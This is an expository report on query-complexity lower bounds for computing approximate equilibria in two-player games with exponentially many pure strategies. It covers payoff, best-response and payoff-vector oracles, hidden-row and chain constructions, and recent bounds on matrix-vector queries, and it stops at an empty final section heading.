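# Query lower bounds for computing equilibria in games with exponentially many pure strategies

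## Large games, equilibria and the oracles that describe them

A game consists of a set of players, a list of pure strategies for each of them, and a rule that gives every player a payoff once all have chosen. An equilibrium is a way of playing in which no player can gain by switching strategies alone. Computer scientists have long studied how hard equilibria are to compute, and query complexity is one way to measure this. The algorithm starts with no information about the payoffs and can get it only by querying an oracle, a procedure that answers questions of one fixed kind. The query complexity of computing an equilibrium is the number of queries the best algorithm needs on the worst game.

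This way of counting suits games whose payoff tables are too large to write down. A strategy may be a route through a road network, a plan for every hand of a card game, or a paragraph in a debate. If it takes n bits to name a strategy, there can be N = 2^n of them. The question is whether the number of queries an algorithm needs to find an equilibrium grows like a power of n or a power of N.

### Payoffs, mixed strategies and the value of a game

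Take two players, one who picks a row of a table and one who picks a column. If the row player picks i and the column player picks j, the first receives A(i, j) and the second B(i, j), with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, has this payoff matrix A for the row player:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
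| **paper** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **scissors** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the players draw independently from mixed strategies x and y, the row player expects

A(x, y) = Σ x(i) · y(j) · A(i, j), summed over all i and j.

A(i, y) is the same quantity when the row player plays pure strategy i, and B is defined the same way for the column player.

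In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so B = −A. With payoffs between 0 and 1 the equivalent condition is B = 1 − A, which shifts the numbers and changes no one's incentives. For these games John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a single number v, the value of the game, with

v = max over x of min over y of A(x, y) = min over y of max over x of A(x, y).

The row player can guarantee v whatever the column player does, and the column player can limit the row player to v. In rock-paper-scissors v = 1/2, and each player guarantees it by choosing all three strategies with equal probability.

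### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A pair of mixed strategies (x, y) is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone:

A(x, y) ≥ A(i, y) − ε for every i, and B(x, y) ≥ B(x, j) − ε for every j.

An ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0 is an exact Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the column player mixes uniformly while the row player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each. The column player gets 0.5 but could get 0.55 by always choosing paper. The row player cannot improve, so this pair of strategies is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium. Some papers on zero-sum games instead require the sum of the two players' possible gains to be at most 2ε, which can change the constants in a bound by a factor of two.

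Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, drops the requirement that the players randomise independently. A mediator draws a pair (i, j) from a joint distribution p and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if, for every rule f that replaces each recommended strategy with some other (or the same) strategy,

E[A(i, j)] ≥ E[A(f(i), j)] − ε,

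and likewise for the column player. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, illustrate the idea with two drivers who approach a crossing. If both stop they get 4 each. If one goes and the other stops, they get 5 and 1, and if both go they get nothing. A traffic light that tells one driver to go and the other to stop, each way round half of the time, is a correlated equilibrium. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and 1 is better than 0. Each driver averages 3 under the light, against 2.5 in the Nash equilibrium where both toss a coin. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which the two recommendations are independent.

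A coarse correlated equilibrium has to withstand only the constant rules, those where a player commits to one fixed strategy k before hearing any recommendation:

E[A(i, j)] ≥ E[A(k, j)] − ε for every k, and likewise for the column player.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a win is worth 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, and the mediator draws uniformly from the six pairs that are not ties. Each player averages 1/2 by following the recommendations and would also average 1/2 by always playing any fixed move, so this is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, with equal probability. Switching to scissors then yields 3/4 on average, while rock yields 1/2. A similar switch gains 1/4 for each of the other two recommendations, so the distribution is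 an ε-correlated equilibrium only for ε ≥ 1/4.

For positive ε, the definition of ε-correlated equilibrium has to cover all N^N rules by which a player could replace her N strategies. When ε = 0, testing the rules that replace a single strategy and leave the rest alone is enough. *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)* (Babichenko, 2019) points out that this is not enough when ε is positive. Under the uniform distribution over all strategy pairs, each strategy comes up with probability 1/N, so replacing it gains at most 1/N. With only these rules, the uniform distribution would therefore count as a near-exact equilibrium of every game with large N.

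Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The same is true of the ε-approximate versions, with the same ε. A lower bound for coarse correlated equilibria therefore holds for all three. In zero-sum games the three notions nearly coincide. Let x and y be the frequencies with which a coarse correlated equilibrium recommends each player's strategies. The row player's average payoff is at least A(i, y) for every i and at most A(x, j) for every j, so x and y form a Nash equilibrium. In the example with six pairs, both x and y are uniform.

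### Where exponentially many strategies come from

In the simplest case, each player writes down a string of n bits and so has 2^n pure strategies. A driver who passes through n junctions, with two parallel roads from each to the next, also has 2^n routes, on a map with only 2n roads. In an extensive-form game, which is played in moves along a tree, a pure strategy fixes a move for every situation in which the player might have to act. A player who receives one of 13 card ranks and must decide for each whether to bet or pass has 2^13 = 8,192 pure strategies, and each further rank doubles that number while adding only a few branches to the tree. In the newest example, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models a debate between language models as a game with N = 2^n strategies, where n is the length of a response and is in the hundreds or thousands.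 At n = 300, N is about 2 × 10^90.

A game has "polynomial type" if the number of players and the number of strategies per player are polynomial in the length of the game's description (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010, *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*). None of the examples above has polynomial type. Stochastic games, in which the players' moves also change the state of the world, and Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, also lack it (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*). Papadimitriou and Roughgarden set such games aside in 2008 because the games seemed to need radically different methods.

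A payoff table can also be exponentially large because the game has many players, even if each has few strategies. If n players have two strategies each, a strategy profile, meaning one choice per player, is a string of n bits, and the table has 2^n entries for every player. But a single number describes each player's mixed strategy, and there is only one alternative to any recommended strategy. In a game with two players and 2^n strategies each, a mixed strategy is a list of up to 2^n probabilities, and a player has 2^n − 1 alternatives to any recommendation.

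This report concerns games with few players and very many strategies, but much of the theory was developed for games with many players and few strategies. According to *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013), the work that followed it took the number of players as its main parameter and usually gave each player only a few strategies. Techniques carry over between the two kinds of game because the set of all n-bit strings can serve as the set of strategy profiles in a many-player game or as one player's strategy set in a few-player game. Results do not always carry over. Babichenko tabulates the two kinds separately, and the results differ for approximate correlated equilibria. Randomised algorithms can find these with few payoff queries when there are many players with two strategies each, but not when there are two players with many strategies each.

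Papers on two-player games usually state their bounds in terms of N, which can be misleading. A bound proportional to N counts as "linear" and a bound of √N as an improvement, but both are exponential in n, the length of a strategy's name.

### Four oracles

The table below describes the four standard oracles from the row player's side. The number s is how many pure strategies have positive probability in a mixed strategy (its support size), and b is the number of bits the algorithm uses to write each probability.

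| Oracle | Question | Answer | Length of the question when N = 2^n | Length of the answer when N = 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff query | pure strategies i and j | A(i, j) and B(i, j) | 2n bits | two numbers |
| Expected payoff | mixed strategies x and y | A(x, y) and B(x, y) | s(n + b) bits for each of x and y, with s as large as 2^n | two numbers |
| Best response | the opponent's mixed strategy y | a pure strategy i with the highest A(i, y) | s(n + b) bits | n bits |
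| Payoff vector | the opponent's mixed strategy y | A(i, y) for every i | s(n + b) bits | 2^n numbers |

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much information each query returns. Suppose the column player's mixed strategy y is rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.3. A payoff query for rock against paper returns 0 for the row player and 1 for the column player. An expected-payoff query for the uniform strategy x against y returns 0.5 for both. The best-response oracle returns only "paper". The payoff vector is (0.5, 0.55, 0.45), which determines the other two answers about y, since paper has the largest entry and the three entries average 0.5.

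In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) call the payoff query a value oracle and let an algorithm use it alongside a best-response oracle. The best-response oracle represents an existing good method for optimising against a known opponent, such as a shortest-path program for a driver who knows the traffic. A noisy variant, the smoothed best-response oracle, adds a random bonus to each strategy before choosing.

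A single expected-payoff query can replace exponentially many payoff queries. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, give the example of n players who each mix uniformly over m strategies. One player's expected payoff is then an average over m^n profiles, so computing it exactly takes m^n payoff queries. Jiang and Leyton-Brown assume that the game comes with a fast algorithm for such averages and call this the polynomial expectation property. It can be hard to determine whether a given class of games has this property. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether correlated equilibria are computable in games where each player plays several two-player games at once and keeps only the highest payoff. Dai (2025), in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*, answered this question by showing that these games have the property.

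The payoff-vector query is the strongest of the four. Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues (2023) call it a first-order query in *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria*, because the vector is the gradient of the expected payoff. In their version, each round returns both players' vectors, 2N numbers in total. A payoff-vector query matches what players see in many models of repeated play, where each player learns after every round how all of their own strategies would have done.

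### What a lower bound on queries means

A lower bound of q means that no algorithm can find the required equilibrium in every game with fewer than q queries. The algorithm may base each query on all the answers so far, and it may compute for as long as it likes between queries. Formally, Babichenko defines a query protocol as a map from every possible history of queries and answers to either a next query or a final output. Because these bounds allow unlimited computation, they do not depend on conjectures like P ≠ NP. They do depend on the oracle, so they need not hold for a program that can read the rules of the game directly or make a stronger kind of query.

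Lower bounds are easier to prove for deterministic algorithms. Each query is determined by the previous answers, so a proof can simulate the algorithm and construct the game along the way, always choosing the least helpful answer consistent with the earlier ones. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) does this with payoff-vector queries. After each query, the proof adds a term to the payoff matrix that leaves all earlier answers unchanged. The algorithm would therefore make the same queries if it were run from the start on the finished matrix, so the matrix is a single fixed game on which it does badly. A randomised algorithm would make different queries on the second run, and whether Tsuchiya's bound extends to such algorithms is open.

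A randomised algorithm must give a correct answer with probability at least 2/3 on every game. Its query complexity is usually the expected number of queries it makes on the worst-case game. Hart and Nisan showed that randomised algorithms can need exponentially fewer queries than deterministic ones to find approximate correlated equilibria in games with many players. A lower bound that also covers randomised algorithms is therefore much stronger, and it is usually proved using Yao's principle.

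Yao's principle lets one prove a lower bound for randomised algorithms by finding a probability distribution over games that is hard for deterministic ones. Suppose every deterministic algorithm that makes at most q queries fails with probability above 1/3 on a game drawn from some distribution. Then for every randomised algorithm with the same query limit, there is a game on which it fails with probability above 1/3. This holds because a randomised algorithm chooses at random among deterministic ones, so its average failure probability over the distribution is also above 1/3, and on at least one game its failure probability must be at least that average.

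### Number of questions, length of questions, running time

Complexity in this field can mean three things: the number of queries, the length of the questions and answers in bits, or the running time, which includes writing the questions, reading the answers and all the computation in between. An exponential number of queries forces an exponential running time, but the converse need not hold. An algorithm that has read the entire payoff table needs no more queries, yet computing a Nash equilibrium from the table is still PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems for which no one knows a fast method.

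The length of a query matters because a single query can reveal a great deal. Hadiji and colleagues show that if all entries of the payoff matrix come from a known countable set, one payoff-vector query reveals the whole matrix. For entries of 0 and 1, the query uses a mixed strategy in which each probability is half the previous one. With three rows and probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, a column that reads 1, 0, 1 from top to bottom has an average payoff of 5/7, and 5 in binary is 101. Each column can therefore be recovered from its average payoff, and the payoff vector contains the averages for all columns. With N = 2^n rows, though, the smallest probability is about 2^(−N) and takes about N digits to write down, so this single query is exponentially long in n. Hadiji and colleagues regard the method as useless in practice, but it rules out the obvious way of proving lower bounds for this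 oracle, which is to construct hard games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1.

A claim that equilibria "need exponential time" with a best-response oracle is also incomplete unless it specifies how the algorithm may write its queries. Hazan and Koren count each call as one unit of time and have the algorithm write each mixed strategy as a list of pure strategies with their probabilities. Their lower bound is on running time, not the number of calls, and the proof counts the distinct strategies that appear in the queries. In the games they construct, one call with the uniform distribution over all N strategies would reveal the equilibrium, but the list for that call has N entries. Chen and colleagues, who study best responses in language games, instead accept any mixed strategy that a fast procedure can sample from, including this uniform distribution. An algorithm that could give such a procedure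 to the oracle would escape Hazan and Koren's argument, at least on those games.

An exact Nash equilibrium can require positive probability on all N strategies, so the output can also be very long. Hart and Nisan therefore measure an algorithm's complexity as the number of queries plus the size of the output's support. This prevents an algorithm from appearing efficient by making few queries but producing an equilibrium too large to inspect.

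### Checking an equilibrium and finding one

Finding an equilibrium might take many queries simply because checking one does, as is the case for some problems. Hart and Nisan give the example of finding the share of ones in a long string of bits. Even if someone supplies the answer "exactly half", confirming it means reading practically the whole string, so the lower bound for finding the share follows directly from the difficulty of checking it.

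The same happens with exact Nash equilibria when there are many players. Hart and Nisan divide n players into pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies, in which one player wins if their two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin. Changing one player's payoff at a single profile is enough to spoil it, so an exact check has to look at nearly all 2^n profiles. If a small error ε is allowed, the checker can avoid this by randomly sampling the opponents' play to estimate whether any player has a better strategy.

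Correlated equilibria are easy to check, even exactly, if their support is small. If a distribution puts positive probability on k profiles, checking it requires only each player's payoffs at those profiles and at the profiles reached when that player alone switches strategy. Hart and Nisan count at most n · m · k payoff queries for n players with m strategies each. For two players with N strategies each, the bound becomes 2Nk, which is again exponential in n when N is, because each of the N strategies is a possible improvement and payoff queries test them one at a time.

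With a best-response oracle, one can rule out profitable deviations without checking every pure strategy. Suppose x and y are the players' mixed strategies in a proposed approximate Nash equilibrium, and each uses k pure strategies. Two oracle calls find best responses to x and y. The players' current payoffs can be computed from k² payoff queries, and the payoffs of the two best responses from 2k more. If neither best response gains more than ε, no other strategy does. Checking a correlated equilibrium takes at most k best-response calls per player, one for each recommendation.

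Approximate equilibria with short descriptions always exist. Richard Lipton and colleagues proved in 2003, as Babichenko reports, that for fixed ε every two-player game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes uniformly over a list of order log N strategies, possibly with repeats. The idea is to draw that many samples from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium. With positive probability, none of the N possible deviations then gains either player more than ε. Since log N is proportional to n, the equilibrium can be written in roughly n² bits, and the check above takes a number of queries polynomial in n.

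In a game with 2^300 strategies per player, someone who guessed an approximate equilibrium could write it down and prove it correct with a manageable number of queries. This makes lower bounds on finding one harder to prove, because the proof cannot rely on the answer being long or hard to check. It also cannot use a game without an equilibrium, since every finite game has one. The proof must instead use games where the equilibrium is placed so that the answers to earlier queries give almost no hint of where to query next.

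## Reading payoffs one entry or one vector at a time

### One good row among N

Suppose the row player has N strategies. One of them, row r, gives the row player a payoff of 1 against every column, and every other row gives 0. The column player gets 1 minus the row player's payoff. The algorithm may know all of this except which row is r, and it can make only payoff queries.

All columns are identical, so the row player's payoff depends only on her own strategy. She gets 1 by always playing r and x(r) by playing a mixed strategy x, so x(r) must be at least 1 − ε in an ε-Nash equilibrium. If ε is below 1/2, she must play r with probability greater than 1/2.

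Now run a deterministic algorithm that makes at most q queries. Until it queries row r, every answer is the same: 0 for the row player and 1 for the column player. So there is one fixed list of q queries that the algorithm works through if it never sees any other answer, and one fixed output (x, y) at the end. The list touches at most q rows, and x puts more than half its weight on at most one row. If r is none of these q + 1 rows, the algorithm goes through the whole list, learns only where r is not, and outputs a wrong answer. When r is equally likely to be any of the N rows, this gives

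probability of success ≤ (q + 1)/N.

By Yao's principle, every randomised algorithm is subject to the same limit on some choice of r. An algorithm therefore needs q ≥ 2N/3 − 1 to succeed with probability 2/3 on every game.

For N = 2^40, where naming a strategy takes 40 bits, this is about 7 × 10^11 queries, which a computer making a billion queries a second would finish in twelve minutes. For N = 2^100, where a name takes 100 bits, it is about 8 × 10^29 queries, and the same computer would need 27 trillion years.

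Allowing a larger ε barely raises the limit. With ε = 0.9, the output needs only x(r) ≥ 0.1, which can hold for ten rows at once, so the limit becomes (q + 10)/N. The same counting argument applies to correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, because the row player's average payoff under a joint distribution is the probability that the mediator recommends r, which must again be at least 1 − ε.

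### Short answers that are hard to find

The answer the algorithm failed to find in 27 trillion years is 100 bits long. Other games can need longer answers, but the sampling argument of Lipton and colleagues keeps them to order log N strategies per player for fixed ε. For zero-sum games it is easy to work out how many samples are enough. Let (x\*, y\*) be an exact equilibrium of a game with value v. Draw t strategies at random from x\* and t from y\*, and let x̂ and ŷ be the mixed strategies that choose uniformly from the two lists. For any one row i, the payoff A(i, ŷ) is an average of t independent payoffs whose mean is at most v. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, puts the probability that it exceeds v + ε/2 at no more than exp(−tε²/2). The same bound holds for the probability that a given column pushes A(x̂, j) below v − ε/2. There are 2N such bad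 events, so some draw avoids all of them as soon as 2N · exp(−tε²/2) is below 1, which means

t > 2 ln(2N)/ε².

With such a draw, no row earns more than v + ε/2 against ŷ and no column holds x̂'s payoff below v − ε/2, so neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. For ε = 0.1, the lists have about 5,700 entries when N = 2^40 and 14,000 when N = 2^100. At 100 bits per name, the longer list takes up 175 kilobytes. Logarithmic length is the best possible in general, because some games need supports of order log N whenever ε is below 1/2, according to results cited in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley and Savani, 2013).

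How likely is a guess to be right? Ben Daniel (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search*, answers this for symmetric constant-sum games, in which both players have the same N = 2^n strategies and A(i, j) + A(j, i) = 1. An algorithm proposes a pair of mixed strategies at random, before it has seen any payoffs. The best probability of success that it can guarantee is, to leading order in the exponent,

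2^(−n²/4c), where c = 1 − H(1/2 + ε)

and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. For ε = 0.1 the constant c is about 0.029. With n = 100 the leading term comes to roughly 2^(−86,000), whereas a blind guess at the hidden row succeeds with probability 2^(−100). The leading exponent stays the same even if the algorithm may first make N^o(1) adaptive payoff queries, a number that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. This allowance includes every number of queries polynomial in n.

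The hard games here are tournaments, in which one strategy of each pair beats the other, and a hidden set of about √N = 2^(n/2) strategies beats everything outside it. A rough count explains the exponent. Suppose the hidden strategies beat one another at random, and the algorithm mixes uniformly over s of them. Each hidden strategy then earns more than 1/2 + ε against the mix with probability about 2^(−cs). Since there are 2^(n/2) hidden strategies, s must be about n/(2c) for none of them to earn that much. But a random strategy belongs to the hidden set with probability only 2^(−n/2), so n/(2c) random strategies all belong to it with probability 2^(−n²/(4c)).

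A lower bound can apply to the search for a good contract even when an oracle supplies the equilibrium. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who pays two agents a share of the reward if a project succeeds. The agents choose among m costly actions that the principal can't see, and each contract leads to some equilibrium between them. The best contract is always a "critical" one, with the smallest payments that induce a particular choice of actions. For some reward functions in which actions substitute for one another, there are only on the order of m critical contracts. Even so, an algorithm with an oracle that returns the best equilibrium for any contract it proposes can't get arbitrarily close to the best contract in polynomial time, because it isn't given the payments that the critical contracts specify.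 When the actions reinforce one another, the paper gives an algorithm that finds the best contract in time polynomial in the number of critical contracts.

### How much of the table an algorithm has to read

For zero-sum games, a randomised algorithm can nearly match the hidden-row bound. Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan published such a method in 1995, and Fearnley and Savani credit the version for payoff queries to Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth. The algorithm keeps a weight for every row and column. In each round it draws one row and one column with probabilities proportional to the weights, reads both in full (about 2N entries), and increases by a multiplicative factor the weights of the strategies that would have done well. After order log N/ε² rounds, the frequencies with which it drew the rows and columns form an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability. The algorithm makes order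 N log N/ε² queries in total, and its output is again a list of order log N/ε² strategies per player.

For N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10^15 queries, ignoring constants. That is a tiny fraction of the table's 10^24 entries, but the number of queries is still exponential in n.

This saving requires randomness. The bounds below combine the hidden-row argument with results that Fearnley and Savani prove or cite. Here δ can be any positive constant.

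| Algorithm | Games | Error ε | Payoff queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | all two-player games | from 1/2 to below 1 | order N |
| Deterministic | even zero-sum games | any constant below 1/2 | order N² |
| Randomised | zero-sum games | any constant below 1/2 | between order N and order N log N |
| Randomised | all two-player games | 0.382 + δ | at most order N log N/δ² |
| Randomised | even zero-sum games | 1/(6N) | order N² |

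An algorithm can reach an error of 1/2 with 2N − 1 queries. It reads any row i to find the column player's best reply j, then reads column j to find the row player's best reply k. The column player plays j, and the row player splits evenly between i and k. The row player gets at least half of what she could get against j, and the column player is playing a best reply half of the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching.

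When the approximation error is below 1/2, the number of queries a deterministic algorithm needs rises to order N². In the proof, an adversary answers the queries and this time hides a column. Suppose the algorithm is looking for a (1/2 − δ)-Nash equilibrium. In each column, the adversary answers the first δN queries with 0 for the row player and 1 for the column player, and all later queries with 1 for the row player and 0 for the column player. An algorithm that makes fewer than δN²/2 queries leaves at least N/2 columns with fewer than δN queries each. When it outputs (x, y), at least one of these columns has probability at most 2/N under y. The adversary chooses such a column, c, as the hidden one and makes it give the column player 1 in every row. All other unread entries give the row player 1.

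The column player could get 1 by switching to c. The row player could get at least 1 − δ − 2/N by mixing uniformly over all rows, since in any column other than c at most a fraction δ of the entries give her 0. The players' payoffs under (x, y) sum to 1, so their possible gains sum to at least 1 − δ − 2/N, and the larger gain is at least half of that. When N > 2/δ, the larger gain is therefore more than 1/2 − δ, so (x, y) is not a (1/2 − δ)-approximate equilibrium.

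This argument does not apply to a randomised algorithm, because no placement of the misleading entries guarantees that the algorithm reads them first. A modest random sample from a column shows that the row player's payoff is 1 in most of its entries.

For general two-player games, where the payoffs need not add up to a constant, Fearnley and Savani find an approximate equilibrium with error just above (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382. They adapt an older algorithm that first solves the zero-sum game with payoffs A − B. If neither player can gain much by deviating from that solution in the original game, the algorithm outputs it. Otherwise the player with more to gain switches to a best response, and the opponent mixes their old strategy with a best response to the switch. A wide gap remained between 0.382 and the tiny error in the last row of the table. Later lower bounds on communication, which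 matter most for players who learn by repeated play, apply to small constant errors.

The last row of the table uses a hidden column c that is much harder to tell from the rest. Column c pays the column player 1 in every row, and every other column pays him 1 in every row except one, chosen at random, where it pays him 0. To rule out a column, an algorithm has to find its exceptional row, which takes about N/2 queries on average, and there are N columns to rule out. The differences are small, so they matter only when the algorithm must give a very accurate answer. If the column player's mixed strategy y puts at most half its weight on c, the row player can secure 1/(2N) by mixing uniformly and the column player can secure 1. One of them can then gain at least 1/(4N) by deviating, which is too much for a 1/(6N)-Nash equilibrium. For exact equilibria, *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff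 Queries* had already shown that a deterministic algorithm must read all N² entries.

Finding exact solutions takes fewer queries if they involve few strategies. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, look for all the Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game. Let k be the number of strategies that appear in at least one equilibrium, counted for whichever player has more of them. They show that every randomised algorithm needs order N · k queries on some games, even if only one of the other player's strategies ever appears. Their upper bound is larger by at most a factor polynomial in k. The lower bound agrees with the other result on exact equilibria. In the game with the exceptional rows, the row player gets 0 against c whatever she does, so every row appears in some equilibrium, which makes k equal to N and N · k equal to N². If only a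 handful of strategies appear in equilibria, little more than N queries are enough, but that is still far too many when N is 2^100.

### Whole vectors at a time

One payoff-vector query solves the hidden-row game, because for any mixed strategy y the answer has a 1 in position r and a 0 everywhere else. Other zero-sum games may need more than one query, but the number is small because of a link between equilibria and repeated play.

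Suppose two players choose mixed strategies for T rounds, and each sees the full payoff vector after every round. A player's external regret is the amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten her actual total. If x̄ and ȳ are the players' average strategies over the T rounds, then

max over i of A(i, ȳ) − min over j of A(x̄, j) = (sum of the two regrets)/T.

The left-hand side is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from (x̄, ȳ), so low regret gives an approximate equilibrium. If both players use multiplicative weights, the regrets grow roughly like √(T log N), and order log N/ε² rounds are enough. Hadiji and colleagues attribute the improvement to order log N/ε to "optimistic" learning rules, in which each player assumes that the next payoff vector will resemble the last one. The sum of the regrets then stays at order log N however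 many rounds they play. Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox method of 2004 had already reached order 1/ε up to logarithmic factors, according to *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025).

With N = 2^100 and ε = 0.01, ln N/ε is about 7,000, so the number of queries is no longer the obstacle. But each answer contains 2^100 numbers for each player, and reading even one answer takes longer than the search for the hidden row did. A best-response oracle would shorten the answer to the n-bit name of a single strategy, but Hazan and Koren's lower bound of order √N would then apply.

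### Why simple games are useless for lower bounds

For a long time nobody had a good lower bound on the number of vector queries, so it was unclear whether order log N/ε of them were necessary. One reason is that a whole matrix of zeros and ones can be read from one payoff vector, using a trick from Hadiji and colleagues. The trick works whenever the entries come from a known countable set, such as all fractions.

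To see why, take two different columns with entries from the set, and let d be their difference. A query with row strategy x gives both columns the same average only if the sum of d(i) · x(i) over all rows is 0. For each d, the strategies that satisfy this equation have zero volume in the space of mixed strategies. A countable set of entries allows only countably many differences d, so these strategies still have zero volume when combined over all d. Almost every x therefore gives a different average for every possible column, and one answer with unlimited precision determines all N columns.

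The hidden-row game, the games in Fearnley and Savani, the games behind Hazan and Koren's √N bound and the chain-like constructions standard in optimisation theory all draw their payoffs from a known finite set, so one vector query is enough to solve any of them. Other known proofs rotate the strategy space step by step to keep the solution hidden from the algorithm, which works when the strategies form a ball but not when they are probability distributions. A game that is hard for vector queries needs real-valued payoffs that depend on the algorithm's queries.

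Hadiji and colleagues built such games for exact equilibria and showed that at least N/2 − 1 queries are necessary, while N queries are enough to reveal any matrix. Their matrices are close to half the identity matrix, and the equilibria mix all N strategies and leave the opponent indifferent between all of hers. If every matrix consistent with the answers so far has the same equilibrium, the equilibrium strategies must be linear combinations of the strategies already queried, so some linear combination of the answers must be a vector with all entries equal. Hadiji and colleagues prevent this for N/2 − 1 rounds by adjusting the matrix slightly after each query. For approximate equilibria, the same method gave a lower bound of only order log(1/(Nε))/log N queries, and only for errors ε below about N^(−4).

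### The exponent two thirds

The lower bound for approximate equilibria now has a tight exponent in ε. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, prove that a deterministic algorithm needs order ε^(−2/3) payoff-vector queries, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of strategies is at least polynomially large in 1/ε. Exponentially large games easily meet this condition.

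Their matrix is a chain of simple pieces. Written so that the row player maximises, it is

A = u₁(v₀ − v₁)ᵀ + u₂(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ + … + u_T(v_(T−1) − v_T)ᵀ + u_(T+1) v_Tᵀ.

Each u has one entry per row and each v has one entry per column. A piece uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is u(i) · v(j). Every entry of v₀ is the same small positive number α. The other vectors are chosen at random as the algorithm runs, with u_t and v_t orthogonal to every strategy queried up to round t. Later pieces therefore contribute nothing to earlier answers, and each query reveals at most one more link of the chain.

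A player who knew all of the u's could weight the rows in proportion to u₁ + u₂ + … + u_(T+1). The u's are orthogonal unit vectors, so the weighted sum of the rows telescopes, with (v₀ − v₁) + (v₁ − v₂) + … + v_T = v₀, and the player earns the same positive amount against every column. These weights can be negative, but probabilities can't, so Kornowski and Shamir give every strategy a twin with the opposite payoffs. A negative weight on one strategy then becomes a positive weight on its twin.

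After T queries, the algorithm's output is orthogonal to u_(T+1), so the sum no longer telescopes. With high probability, some column then gives the output a payoff of 0 or less. The vectors' lengths must keep all payoffs between −1 and 1, and the best choice of lengths makes the missed payoff about T^(−3/2). An algorithm therefore needs at least about ε^(−2/3) queries to get an error below ε.

Algorithms caught up with this bound in two steps. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, by Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, lowered the number of queries from about 1/ε to ε^(−8/9), and *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026), by the same three researchers, lowered it to ε^(−2/3). Their method replaces the game with a series of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving far from the current strategies. Each query either brings the easier game closer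 to a solution or reveals something new about A. The algorithm uses this new information to improve an approximate copy of A, which can happen only a limited number of times. For ε = 0.001, 1/ε, ε^(−8/9) and ε^(−2/3) are 1,000, about 460 and 100. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which are powers of n when N = 2^n, so at moderate accuracy the older methods may well need fewer queries.

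The lower bounds of Kornowski and Shamir and of Hadiji and colleagues do not grow with N when ε is constant. In 2026, Tsuchiya used regret to prove that a deterministic algorithm needs at least (1/48) log₂ N queries when ε ≤ 1/12 and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. This is only three queries for N = 2^100, but it shows that the number of queries must grow in proportion to n. For constant ε, the upper bound of order log N/ε grows at the same rate.

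The construction, whose final form Tsuchiya obtained with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, again has a hidden row. This row has payoff 0 against every column, and there is a hidden column against which every strategy the row player has tried so far has payoff −1/3. The hidden row and column form a pure equilibrium. At the start, every row is a candidate for the hidden one. Keeping the earlier answers valid requires eliminating about half of the remaining candidates in each round, so the argument works for about log₂ N rounds. Over k such rounds, the two players' regrets add up to at least k/3.

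To turn this into a bound on queries, let an algorithm make q queries and then repeat its output until round k. Each query adds at most 2 to the total regret. If the output is a 1/12-Nash equilibrium, each repetition adds at most 1/6. So k/3 ≤ 2q + k/6, which gives q ≥ k/12. Since k can be chosen to be at least (log₂ N)/4, the algorithm needs at least (log₂ N)/48 queries.

Kornowski and Shamir's bound, like Tsuchiya's, covers only deterministic algorithms. Optimisation theorists have extended similar bounds to randomised algorithms by changing the objective function in a nonlinear way, but the payoff of a matrix game must be linear in each player's strategy.

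Tsuchiya also shows that when ε is small, any two deterministic learners need at least order log N/ε rounds for their average strategies to become an ε-Nash equilibrium, even if each learner sees everything the other sees. The deterministic algorithm of Karmarkar and colleagues needs far fewer queries for small ε, so in the worst case the equilibrium it outputs can't be the plain average of the strategies it queried.

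## Why a best-response oracle still leaves an exponential cost

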